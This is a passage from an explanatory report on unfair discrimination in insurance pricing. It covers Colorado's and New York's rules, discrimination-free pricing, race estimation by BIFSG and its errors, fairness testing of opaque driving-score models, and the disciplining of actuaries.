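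When Chibanda wrote, no plaintiff had won a disparate impact case against an insurer. A large difference between groups proves little without the other steps of a disparate impact analysis. If one group is younger on average, its members will pay more for car insurance on average, even when the insurer charges every 20-year-old the same.

### Colorado's definition

Colorado's legislature combined the two approaches in 2021. Under *C.R.S.A. § 10-3-1104.9*, unfair discrimination includes a use of external consumer data, or of a model built on such data, that meets all of these conditions:

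| Element | What it means for the driving score |
|---|---|
| The data or model has a correlation with race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression | Drivers of one race tend to get worse scores |
| Its use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for that group | Those drivers pay more, on average, because of the score |
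| The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs | They pay more than the difference in their claims would justify |

Intent is not an element, so an insurer can break the law without ever considering race. The third element still takes cost into account. If the score makes one group's premiums 20% higher on average and that group's claims also cost 20% more, the insurer has a good defence. If the claims cost only 8% more, the insurer needs another justification for the remaining 12 percentage points.

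The third element is awkwardly worded because it compares an outcome, which might be in dollars, with a unitless correlation. The legislature did not set a threshold for "reasonable" or specify whether to compare whole groups or only people who are alike in other respects. It left the testing methods to the insurance commissioner.

The definition covers external data, so it applies to an insurer's own records of past claims only when a model combines them with external data. The ordinary cost-based rule still applies to car insurance in Colorado, so the driving score has to satisfy both rules.

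The commissioner's rules must let insurers use models the state has already assessed and found not to be unfairly discriminatory, so one favourable review of a vendor's score might help all of that vendor's customers. Documents the state obtains under the statute are confidential, and a driver who sues the insurer cannot get them from the state or use them as evidence.

### How a permitted variable can stand in for race

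Removing race from a model does not remove its influence if other variables carry the same information. People disagree about whether this is proxy discrimination when nobody intended it. According to Chibanda, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the main trade group for car and home insurers, says proxy discrimination requires intent, as when an employer rejects people with grey hair to avoid older workers. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, says it can be unintentional, and gives the example of a variable that stops predicting claims once the analyst controls for race.

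The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, defined proxy discrimination in 2021 as requiring intent. NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026) is a model law for states to copy, and its summary describes proxy discrimination as unfairly discriminatory in all kinds of insurance.

Rating variables are often partly proxies for traits such as race or income and partly genuine signs of risk. For example, a 2007 Federal Trade Commission study, which Chibanda summarises, found that credit-based insurance scores predicted car claims less strongly after controlling for race, ethnicity and income, but still predicted them.

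Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, separate the two parts mathematically, without reference to intent. Write Y for the cost of claims, x for the characteristics an insurer may use, and d for the protected one. They compare three prices:

- Best-estimate price: μ(x, d) = E[Y | x, d]
- Unaware price: μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)
- Discrimination-free price: h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

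The sums run over the protected groups. The best-estimate price is the expected cost given everything known, including race, so it discriminates directly. An insurer gets the unaware price by deleting race from the data. This price is still an average of the best-estimate prices for the different races, weighted by P(d | x), the probability that someone with characteristics x belongs to race d. The discrimination-free price uses weights P*(d) that are the same for everybody, so a customer's characteristics no longer affect the price by acting as a proxy for race.

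Suppose an insurer has two risk classes of equal size, and customers belong to group A or group B:

| | Cost for group A | Cost for group B | Share of class in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 100 | 150 | 20% |
| Class 2 | 200 | 300 | 80% |

The unaware prices are

Class 1: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110
Class 2: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 300 = 280

Within either group, class 2 costs twice as much as class 1. The unaware price for class 2 is about 2.5 times the price for class 1, because the insurer also charges class 2 for having more members of group B. A member of group A in class 2 costs the insurer 200 but pays 280.

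Half of all customers belong to group B, so the natural fixed weights are 50% and 50%:

Class 1: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 125
Class 2: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 300 = 250

Class 2 now pays exactly twice as much as class 1, but the insurer would lose money because the average price is 187.50 and the average cost is 195. Raising both prices by 4%, to 130 and 260, covers the cost. Giving group B a weight of 60% in both classes produces the same two prices.

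A correlation between a variable and race is not enough to cause this problem. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) shows that cost must also differ between the groups after allowing for the permitted variables. If class 1 cost 100 and class 2 cost 200 for both groups, the unaware prices would be 100 and 200 however the groups were distributed between the classes. The paper gives the example of driving data so informative that knowing a driver's sex adds nothing to the prediction of claims. A vendor could reasonably hope to show the same for race, but would need evidence. If one group drives more often on dangerous roads and the score does not measure road type, the groups' costs will still differ at the same score, and the best remedy may be to add road type to the model.

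### Why opaque models make proxies harder to see

In the two-class example, an analyst who knew the customers' groups could add group to a GLM and see the multiplier for class 2 fall from about 2.5 to 2. A boosted-tree model has no such multiplier. It may combine trip times, stopping patterns and phone type in ways that separate racial groups quite well, though no single input looks suspicious. Lindholm and colleagues point out that this inference of group membership happens implicitly when the insurer fits the model, and that a complex model can make it hard for the user to see.

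Explanation methods do not solve the problem, because they divide a prediction among the model's inputs, and race is not one of them. A Shapley value might correctly attribute 15 points of a score to night driving without showing how much of that reflects the danger of driving at night and how much reflects the racial makeup of night-shift workers.

A vendor's secrecy makes it harder to find the cause, but the actuary can still calculate a discrimination-free price by treating the score band as x. The insurer has the bands and claims this requires, but not each driver's race. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that an insurer generally has to collect the protected characteristic to stop other variables from standing in for it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers the case in which the insurer has only a version of that information altered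 to protect privacy. US regulators have mostly looked to estimates of race from names and addresses instead.

### Fairness criteria can conflict

The discrimination-free price does not make the two groups pay the same. Group B is concentrated in the more expensive class, so it still pays more on average:

| Pricing rule | Class 1 | Class 2 | Average paid by A | Average paid by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
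| Best estimate | 100 (A), 150 (B) | 200 (A), 300 (B) | 120 | 270 |
| Unaware | 110 | 280 | 144 | 246 |
| Discrimination-free, after uplift | 130 | 260 | 156 | 234 |
| One price for all | 195 | 195 | 195 | 195 |

Every row raises the same total premium. Lindholm and colleagues compare the avoidance of proxy discrimination with three criteria from the machine learning literature:

- **Demographic parity:** prices have the same distribution in every group. In the example, only the single price of 195 achieves this without using group membership.
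- **Equalised odds:** among people with the same claims, price does not depend on group.
- **Predictive parity:** among people who pay the same price, claims do not depend on group. The unaware price fails, because in class 1 everyone pays 110 but members of A cost 100 and members of B cost 150. The best-estimate prices pass, but only by charging people according to their group.

It has been proved that a price can avoid proxy discrimination but fail all three criteria, and that a price can satisfy demographic parity but still use proxies. Demographic parity also depends on who buys from an insurer, so one company could satisfy it while another with identical rating tables does not.

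Removing a proxy can even widen the gap between the groups' average prices. If the costs in the example are swapped, group A costs 150 in class 1 and 300 in class 2, group B costs 100 and 200, and each group costs 180 on average. The unaware prices are 140 and 220, so group B pays 204 on average and group A pays 156. The discrimination-free prices, scaled to cover costs, are 120 and 240, which raises group B's average to 216 and lowers group A's to 144. Group B pays more because the unaware price in class 2 included a discount for the many group B members there, who cost less than group A members in the same class.

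In a debate covered by InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance*, Iowa insurance commissioner Doug Ommen asked why regulators need the concept of proxy discrimination if they are only deciding whether disparate impact is a problem. They need both concepts if they care about how a price is built as well as who pays more, because reducing one problem can worsen the other.

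The choice of comparison also affects whether the original unaware prices of 110 and 280 are lawful. They satisfy the cost-based rule because each class pays its average cost. In Colorado, they might also pass if the right comparison is between whole groups, since group B pays 246 and costs 270. They might fail if the right comparison is between people who differ only in class, because being in class 2 raises the price by more than it raises the cost.

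The discrimination-free prices have the opposite difficulty. A regulator applying a strict cost-based rule could object that class 1 pays 130 but costs 110. The insurer would then have to argue that its prices reflect cost once group membership is held constant.

### Do lower-risk customers pay for fairness?

The usual objection to restricting predictive variables is that it makes careful people pay for risky ones. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts, for example, prohibit credit-based scores in car insurance. If a state similarly banned the classes in the example, everyone would pay 195, including class 1 customers who cost 110. An insurer in a neighbouring state without the ban would charge those customers far less.

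Lindholm and colleagues reply that an insurer should keep such variables but stop them from acting as proxies. Under their method, drivers in class 2 still pay twice as much as those in class 1, so those who can move to class 1 still have a reason to. This is a convincing argument against outright bans, which remove a variable's own predictive value along with its proxy effect.

The objection still partly holds. Under the discrimination-free price, class 1 customers pay 130 instead of 110, and the insurer loses 20 on each class 2 customer. A competitor that kept the unaware prices could take the class 1 customers and leave the first insurer with the losses. The researchers acknowledge that limits on pricing information can lead to cross-subsidies, adverse selection and less accurate predictions. In one of their simulated examples, the mean squared error rose from 197 for the unaware price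 to 218 for the discrimination-free price.

Any ban on using race already has this kind of drawback. Under the unaware prices, members of group A in class 1 pay 110 although they cost 100 to insure, and few people now regard this as a reason to price by race. The dispute is over how much further to go. Competition is a good reason for the state to decide, because an insurer could lose its best customers if its actuary alone adopted discrimination-free prices. The actuary might also struggle to get those rates approved in a state with only the cost-based rule.

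## How are opaque models tested for unfair discrimination?

A state can test an opaque model for unfair discrimination by comparing approvals or prices across groups of customers. The tester can run this outcome test without seeing the code, using only a record of each decision and a label for each customer's group. The same test works on a rating table, a neural network or a human underwriter, so a vendor cannot block it by refusing to explain its model.

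In the running case, the insurer can also separate the effect of the driving score from the rest of its price. It prices every driver twice, once with the score and once with a GLM refitted without it, and compares the change across groups. With invented figures:

| | Average premium without the score | Average premium with the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $1,000 | $985 | −1.5% |
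| Group B | $1,100 | $1,125 | +2.3% |

Group B already paid 10% more before the insurer bought the score, perhaps because its members are younger or drive further. The score widens the gap to about 14%. Colorado's statute concerns external data, so its regulator would want the insurer to explain the extra four percentage points. An outcome test cannot identify which driving habit widens the gap, and the insurer cannot run one until it knows who belongs to which group.

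### Estimating race from names and addresses

The usual way to estimate customers' race is Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines three clues: surname, first name and area of residence. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(f | r′) × P(g | r′)]

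Here r is a racial group, s the surname, f the first name and g the area, and the sum runs over all the groups. A simplified example with two groups and invented figures shows how the clues combine:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname who belong to the group | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the group with this first name | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Share of the group living in this area | 0.02% | 0.01% |
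| Estimated probability | 80% | 20% |

If the same person moves to an area where 0.005% of Black people and 0.02% of White people live, the estimated probability of being Black falls from 80% to 33%. A tester who assigns everyone to their most likely group would now label this person White.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, names and areas are unrelated. This is not quite true, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. From 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the method to estimate race in cases against car lenders, beginning with Ally Bank, and critics questioned whether such estimates could support penalties.

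Xin and colleagues measured the errors on 1.85 million licensed drivers in North Carolina, where voters report their own race when they register. They gave each voter the label with the highest probability. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| Group the voter reported | Voters | Correctly labelled | Labelled White | Share of people with this label who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
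| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% | 20% |

About 81% of the labels were correct, but this average overstates the method's accuracy for Black voters because two-thirds of all the voters were White. The method labelled 140,072 Black voters as White, nearly a third of them, and 82,036 White voters as Black.

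The accuracy of inferred race varies with the data and the probability cut-off. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) reports accuracy of 80% to 90% across six states, but the method found only about 30% to 50% of Black voters when the researchers required a probability above one half. They used the raw probabilities in their own fairness estimates, so they did not have to assign a person with a 45% probability to either group. *STRATA* (2025) reports a 15.1% error rate among Florida voters for the older method, which uses only surname and area. It also describes earlier research in which members of minorities living in affluent areas were often labelled White.

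First names should help predict race, but the standard list covers only 91,526 of them and comes from mortgage applications. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) found that adding first names to surname and area reduced the share of Black people the method could label by 43%. An insurer would need a fallback for customers whose names are not on the list.

### What wrong labels do to a price comparison

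Mislabelling people would usually make a gap between groups look smaller, because each labelled group would include people from the others. Xin and colleagues show this with quoted car insurance premiums. They matched each voter to the average quote for someone of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, assuming a clean record, good credit and the same car. When voters were grouped by reported race, Black voters faced quotes $2.66 a month higher than White voters did.

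Suppose everyone keeps the average quote for their true group, and only the labels change. About a quarter of the people labelled Black are not Black, so the average for that label falls to $2.08 above the true White average. Many Black voters are labelled White, which raises the average for that label by $0.37. The gap between the labels is therefore $1.71, about a third less than the true gap.

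But when the researchers compared the actual quotes by estimated race, the gap was $3.42, larger than the true one. The method tends to miss Black voters in mostly White areas, where quotes are lower, so the people it labels Black come disproportionately from areas with higher quotes. After controlling for age and sex, the gap was still larger by estimated race ($3.26) than by reported race ($2.55). For Hispanic voters, the two methods gave nearly the same gap, $1.49 and $1.51.

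These quotes vary only with ZIP code, age and sex, so they cannot show how well an insurer's whole rating plan treats each group. The study also had no claims data, so it cannot establish whether the $2.66 reflects a real difference in cost. It still raises a serious concern about the labels, because an insurer using them to test its own prices would not know whether they understated or overstated a gap.

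Xin and colleagues therefore recommend treating tests based on estimated race as a diagnostic tool. They also point to a better source of labels, a trusted third party that holds people's reported race and runs the comparison without sharing the race data with the insurer. That would solve the labelling problem, but someone would have to set up and pay for the third party, and customers would have to trust it.

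### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado has come closest to prescribing a complete test. In September 2023 the state published Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which would have applied to life insurers that use external consumer data in deciding whom to insure and at what price. The insurer would have followed these steps every year:

1. **Label the applicants.** Use BIFSG to estimate whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White.
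2. **Compare approvals and premiums.** Fit a regression for approval and another for the premium per $1,000 of cover, with White applicants as the baseline. The only permitted controls are policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. **Check significance.** Stop if the p-value is 0.05 or more. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.
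4. **Check size.** Stop if the approval gap is under five percentage points, or if the group's premium is less than 5% above the average for all policies.
5. **Find the variables responsible.** Fit two more regressions, one without race and one with it, and compare their coefficients.

Suppose an insurer gets these approval results:

| Applicants compared with White applicants | Gap in approval rate | p-value | Statistically significant? | Five points or more? | Further testing? |
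|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7 points | 0.001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hispanic | 3 points | 0.01 | Yes | No | No |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 6 points | 0.20 | No | Yes, but not checked | No |

Only the first gap leads to further testing. The three-point gap is probably real but too small to matter under the draft, and the six-point gap is large enough but might be due to chance.

A p-value depends heavily on the number of applicants. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of Asian applicants, the p-value would be about 0.20 with 60 Asian applicants and a much larger White group. With 240 Asian applicants, it would be about 0.01, and the insurer would have to investigate. A small insurer can therefore pass a test that a large insurer with the same approval rates would fail. The draft partly corrects this over time, because each year's test adds new applications to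 the old ones.

The result also depends on how the tester expresses the gap. If the approval rates behind the seven-point gap are 83% for Black applicants and 90% for the comparison group, their ratio is 0.92. The insurer would pass the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law under which a group's selection rate generally raises concern if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Open Banker, a newsletter on financial regulation, notes that many lenders flag ratios at 80% or 90%, and 0.92 is above both. But the refusal rates are 17% and 10%, so Black applicants are 70% more likely to be refused.

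With premiums, the choice of baseline can hide a gap. The draft compares a group's premiums with those of White policyholders to test whether a gap is statistically significant, but with the average for all policies to measure its size. Suppose White customers hold 60% of policies and pay $2.00 per $1,000 of cover, while another group holds the other 40% and pays $2.14, or 7% more. The second group pays only 4% more than the overall average of about $2.06. The insurer would pass because the affected group is large enough to raise the average.

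The short list of controls can also make an insurer appear to discriminate when it doesn't. Life insurers charge more to people in poor health, but the list leaves out medical information. If one group has more diabetes, its members may face more refusals even if the insurer treats equally healthy people alike. The insurer would then have to continue to the final step, where the regressions include every variable it uses.

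### Does comparing coefficients find unfair discrimination?

The final step checks whether the coefficient of any external variable changes when the insurer adds race to the regression. If it does, the variable is "deemed to have a direct relationship to a disproportionate negative outcome", and the insurer must treat it as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem. There is no minimum size for the change, so a change from 0.412 to 0.411 would count.

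Coefficients nearly always move a little when an analyst adds a variable. In the logistic regression that the draft prescribes for approvals, they can move even if the new variable is unrelated to the old ones. With no allowance for chance or trivial changes, an insurer that reached this step could have to fix nearly every external variable it used, including some that had nothing to do with the original gap.

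The draft has a more basic flaw that could let a real proxy pass. It compares coefficients in a model of the insurer's own prices, but race has no effect on those prices once the analyst has controlled for everything that determines them. In the earlier two-class example, class partly stands in for group, but class 1 customers pay 110 and class 2 customers pay 280 whatever their group. A regression of price on class finds a difference of 170, and adding group to the regression doesn't change it, so class passes.

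The comparison would work if the insurer ran it on claims, because costs in the example depend on group. Adding group would then lower the multiplier for class 2 and reveal the proxy.

Testing an opaque model with a linear regression is likely to give arbitrary results. The regression only approximates a boosted-tree model, since it has no terms for most of the combinations of variables that the trees use. Race may then appear to explain part of the price only because it is correlated with something the regression left out, so whether a variable passes would depend on how well the regression fits the model. If the external variable is a vendor's finished score, the test can flag the score as a whole but cannot identify which of its inputs is responsible.

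The draft test also does not match the statute, which treats a negative outcome for a protected group as unfair discrimination only if it exceeds the reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses. The insurer would look for a negative outcome in the early steps and for a sort of correlation with race in the last one, but it would never compare the outcome with deaths or claims. An insurer could therefore have to drop a variable even if cost fully justified its effect on price.

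Life insurers would have trouble supplying that comparison because most of the people they insure today will not die for decades. It is therefore fair to start with approvals and premiums, and the early steps are a reasonable way to find gaps worth investigating. But this difficulty does not justify calling a variable unlawful because a coefficient changed.

The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, presented its own version on 17 June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Xin and colleagues say it gives insurers more choice over outcomes, controls and the method of estimating race. Insurers would also control for the model's output, so they would look only for gaps that the output does not explain.

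Controlling for the model's score would help detect an underwriter who treats applicants with the same score differently, but it would hide discrimination in the score itself. If a driving score put most drivers from one group in the worst band, a tester who compared only drivers with equal scores would find no gap.

### New York's circular letter

New York chose a less prescriptive approach that covers car insurance as well as life insurance. On 11 July 2024 its Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on the use of AI and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, set out the assessment that an insurer should carry out:

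1. Check whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers, for any protected class whose members the insurer can identify or reasonably infer. If there is no sign of one, the assessment can end.
2. If there is, look for a legitimate and lawful explanation. If there is none, change the model or data and start again.
3. If there is an explanation, search for a less discriminatory alternative that would reasonably meet the insurer's business needs, and document the search. If one exists, adopt it and start again. If none exists, keep managing the risk and repeat the search at least once a year.

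The steps resemble the disparate impact test from employment law, except that the insurer carries them out itself, without a customer having to sue first. It does this before it uses the model, at regular intervals afterward, and after any material change, so a vendor's update to the driving score could require the insurer to repeat the whole assessment.

The department lists six kinds of measure and encourages insurers to use several. They include the ratio of approval rates, the odds of refusal, and the difference in average outcomes relative to how much outcomes vary. Insurers can also use significance tests, measure how a small change in an input affects the chance of a bad outcome, and look for the variables that drive a gap. For approval rates of 83% and 90%, some of the measures give the following results:

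| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.83 ÷ 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Odds ratio for refusals | (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) | 1.84 |
| Standardised difference | 0.07 ÷ 0.34 | 0.21 |

All three figures describe the same applicants, but the first and last look mild and the odds ratio looks serious. The department sets no thresholds, so an insurer could emphasise whichever figure suits it. Choosing the measure and its limit before seeing the results would make a passing result more convincing. For prices, which nearly every car insurance customer receives, the standardised difference or a regression is more useful than either approval measure.

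Insurers do not have to collect race data for these tests. The department mentions the older surname-and-area method as one way to estimate race but does not endorse any particular method. It also expects a qualitative assessment in which the insurer explains how the system works and why its variables are logically related to a customer's risk. An insurer that uses a secret driving score could complete the statistical tests and still struggle to give that explanation.

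The search for alternatives is the most demanding part. The insurer in the running case cannot remove night driving from the vendor's model, but it can change how it uses the score or look elsewhere. Its options might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Option | Share of the score's gain in accuracy retained | Points added to the premium gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Score as proposed, with factors from 0.85 to 1.30 | 100% | 4 |
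| Same score, with factors from 0.92 to 1.15 | 80% | 2 |
| A rival vendor's score | 95% | 1 |
| No score | 0% | 0 |

The rival's score is hard to reject at a similar cost. Without it, the insurer would have to decide whether losing a fifth of the gain in accuracy still "reasonably" meets its needs, and the department does not specify how much accuracy an insurer should give up for a given improvement in fairness. An actuary can calculate the figures in this table, but somebody with authority over the insurer's business has to choose which row to adopt, much as the governance forum does in the Financial Reporting Council's example of bias in motor pricing.

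New York also holds insurers responsible for understanding the external data and AI systems they use, even when a vendor developed them. An insurer may not rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a product complies, and it cannot cite the vendor's proprietary algorithm to justify giving a customer vague reasons for an unfavorable decision. These rules are stricter than ASOP No. 56, under which a reasonable attempt to understand a model can be enough.

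Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) describes audit rights and vendor cooperation as required terms in insurers' contracts. According to Alvarez and colleagues, insurers should include them "where appropriate and available". Alvarez and colleagues are more likely to be right, because the department borrowed the provision from the NAIC's Model Bulletin, which has the same qualification.

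The letter interprets existing law and creates no new law. Alston & Bird also notes that the letter has no compliance date and that the department's staff would not say when examinations would begin.

### Testing car insurance against claims

Colorado has also been working on a test for car insurers and asked for comments on the data it planned to collect from them. In April 2025 a committee replied in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025). Its main point was that nobody can establish unfair discrimination by analysing premiums without losses, the approach that the life insurance draft would have required.

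The Academy's committee recommended comparing premiums and claims separately for each main type of cover, such as liability and collision. An invented example shows why. Suppose claims are 65% of premiums for most drivers, on both types of cover:

| Drivers in group B | Premium | Claims | Claims ÷ premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | $600 | $450 | 75% |
| Collision | $400 | $200 | 50% |
| Total | $1,000 | $650 | 65% |

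Group B's total premiums look the same as everyone else's, but its members pay too much for collision cover and too little for liability cover. A regulator that collected only one premium figure per policy would miss this.

Claims are also hard to match to premiums. If the state collects data up to 31 July 2024, the data will include the premium for a six-month policy that began on 1 July but no claims from its last five months. Some injury claims take years to settle, and a customer may change the deductible halfway through a policy. If one group has newer policies than another, careless matching could make the first group's claims look too low and its prices too high.

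Insurers also express the same relative prices in different ways. One may apply a factor of 0.80 to drivers who qualify for a discount and 1.00 to the rest, while another applies 1.00 and 1.25. A regulator comparing only the factors would see a discount at one company and a surcharge at the other. The committee warned that the state might have to consult each company's filed rating plan to interpret such figures.

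The committee suggested that companies that already estimate drivers' race could include those estimates. It said the state should make this optional, since few insurers were likely to have estimates and some might hesitate to share them. It also suggested collecting latitude and longitude so that the state could add census data about each area. This would help the state study income, for example, but an area's racial makeup is a poor substitute for a driver's own race.

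For the driving score, the most informative test would compare claims for each estimated racial group within each score band. If drivers in the worst band cost 1.30 times the base on average, but those labelled Black cost only 1.15 times the base, the score overcharges that group. The test needs a lot of data, because a difference of that size among 1,000 drivers could easily be luck, and mislabelled drivers would make it harder to detect. A large insurer could run the test over several years, or the state could pool data from several insurers that use the same vendor.

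### No required test yet

Colorado has not adopted its draft testing rules. The state extended its governance regulation to car and health insurers in August 2025, but Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) noted that the testing draft had not been updated since September 2023. The law firm also criticised the error rate that BIFSG would introduce, and was unsure whether the state still intended to require BIFSG. The Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for US actuaries in car, home and business insurance, told members who work with driving data that detailed guidance on testing was still pending.

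Colorado's governance regulation requires insurers to describe the tests they have run under the state's requirements and to remedy any unfair discrimination those tests detect, but the state has set no testing requirements. Life insurers asked what to write in their reports, and in October 2024 the Colorado Division of Insurance waived the description for them in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*.

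The state reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026, three weeks before car insurers' first annual reports were due, and extended the waiver to car and health insurers. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver lasts for each type of insurance until the state adopts a testing rule for that type. The rest of the governance regulation still applies. There was no sign of a testing rule by early December 2026.

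An officer of a car insurer could therefore truthfully attest to compliance in July 2026 even if the company had not tested its driving score for racial effects by any prescribed method. The statute's ban on unfair discrimination applies even without a test. An insurer that waits for the rule saves money now but would have little evidence to offer if the commissioner questioned its prices.

The waiver also means that the public can learn little from insurers' own reports, which the statute would keep confidential anyway. Academic work such as the North Carolina study is a better guide to how the tests behave, although it cannot show how often insurers' models would fail them.

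### What a signer can conclude from a pass

Suppose the actuary in the running case tests the driving score and finds no large gap. A careful statement of the result might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The actuary estimated the race of 48,000 insured drivers from their names and where they lived, and compared premiums calculated with and without the driving score. The score changed the average premium of each estimated group by less than 2%. Within each score band, claims for each group were within 10% of predicted claims, except that the worst band had too few Hispanic drivers to support a conclusion. Errors in the race estimates could hide or exaggerate a difference. The actuary did not test for differences by religion, disability or other protected characteristics. The results apply only to version 4.2 of the score.

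The actuary could reasonably say that the tests found no large racial effect in the insurer's current business. The score could still contain a proxy for race, because a proxy could raise premiums for some members of a group and lower them for others, leaving the group's average unchanged. The results also may not hold for a version the vendor releases next month or for customers the insurer attracts in another state.

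The legal effect of passing a test depends on the state where the insurer files its rates. In a state with only the cost-based rule, the actuary's certification rests mainly on how well prices match claims, and the racial comparison is extra evidence. In New York, an insurer that finds no disproportionate effect can end its assessment until the next scheduled test or material change. In Colorado, the actuary could certify the rates based on a good test result, but there is no approved method that would protect the insurer if the commissioner later disagreed.

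## Are actuaries held to account, and does their review catch errors?

An actuary who certifies rates carelessly can face a disciplinary complaint, and a client who loses money can sue. Such complaints and lawsuits are rare, and no published disciplinary case appears to concern a machine learning model. Policyholders therefore depend heavily on the actuary's own review, and experiments on people who check a computer's advice give reason to doubt that this review catches most errors.

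### Complaints in the United States

The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD) hears complaints against members of five US actuarial organisations. Its chair and vice-chairs can dismiss a weak complaint. The full board can hold a hearing, after which it dismisses the case, counsels the actuary or recommends a penalty. The ABCD cannot impose the penalty itself, so the actuary's membership organisations decide whether to reprimand, suspend or expel the actuary.

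The figures below come from the board's *Annual Summary of Activities 2023* (2024), *Annual Summary of Activities 2024* (2025) and *Annual Summary of Activities 2025* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for guidance | 119 | 96 | 114 |
| New complaints | 14 | 6 | 19 |
| Complaints closed | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| – dismissed, with or without guidance | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| – actuary counselled | 1 | 2 | 1 |
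| – discipline recommended | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The American Academy of Actuaries alone has about 21,000 members, so even the 19 complaints in 2025 were fewer than one per thousand actuaries. The board has closed 716 complaints since it began work in 1992 and recommended discipline in 61 of them, about one in twelve.

Actuaries contact the board much more often to ask for advice. A board member usually talks to them in confidence. Some of their questions in 2025 resembled the running case. They asked about using Copilot and other AI tools in calculations, and about software that might not comply with the standards. They also asked about signing an opinion when other people had done most of the work, and about managers who wanted them to sign defective rate filings. This service may prevent more bad signatures than the complaints process does, but the public cannot learn how often an actuary refused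 to sign after such a call.

### Complaints in the United Kingdom

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) received 13 complaints in the year to May 2025, down from 23 the year before, according to its *Statistical report on caseload between 1 June 2024 and 31 May 2025*. A panel of one IFoA member and one lay person decides whether each complaint deserves investigation, and it accepted eight. Another panel then considers the evidence in private and can invite the actuary to accept a penalty. Disputed cases go to a tribunal, which usually sits in public. Misconduct means falling "significantly short" of the standards others might reasonably expect, so an ordinary mistake is not misconduct.

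Most of these cases had little to do with calculations. The eight accepted complaints concerned matters such as exam cheating, falsified documents, a criminal conviction and a breach of confidentiality. The main technical problem was errors in reports on dividing pensions in divorce. One actuary who produced such a report and failed to take responsibility for its errors accepted a reprimand and a £2,000 fine. In an earlier case about a pension scheme's terms for exchanging pension for cash, a panel of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2023) invited the former scheme actuary to accept a reprimand and a £2,500 fine.

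The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) takes over cases that raise important issues of public interest, such as a large loss or harm to many people. Under its *Actuarial Scheme*, it can investigate individual actuaries but not their firms. It opened seven investigations in the year to March 2026, all into auditors or accountants, according to its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026*. Penrose Foss, who leads the FRC's enforcement work, expects "extensive scrutiny" of the use of AI in the coming year and says people under investigation must be ready to explain and justify their use of it.

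An actuary who had relied on a secret driving score might be unable to do that, and the FRC could not easily get the missing material itself. In these cases it can compel only members and member firms of the professional bodies to hand over material. A software vendor is neither, so it could refuse to show the FRC its code, just as it refused the actuary.

Both countries' systems also depend largely on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. The FRC inspects the work of auditors, and its own teams supplied about a third of the 44 cases it opened for assessment in the year to March 2026. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Regulatory Board Report 2023–2025* describes reviews of actuaries' work in one area at a time, including data science and AI in February 2024. These reviews can spread good practice, but they are a poor way to find one insurer's bad pricing model.

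### Equitable Life

The FRC has a role in actuarial work because of the failure of Equitable Life, a British mutual insurer. For about thirty years, until 1988, Equitable sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into an income. The guarantees cost little while interest rates were high but became expensive when rates fell in the 1990s, and Equitable had not set aside enough money for them. It tried to recover the cost by paying smaller final bonuses to customers who used the guarantee, but in July 2000 the House of Lords ruled that this was unlawful. Equitable closed to new customers that December and later cut the value of policies.

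Lord Penrose's official inquiry, which reported in 2004, criticised both Equitable and its regulators. For much of the 1990s, the company's chief executive was also its appointed actuary, a role that included advising the board on whether the company was financially sound. After the report, the government asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the profession, which then wrote its own technical standards. Morris recommended independent oversight, and in 2006 the FRC took over setting standards through a new Board for Actuarial Standards.

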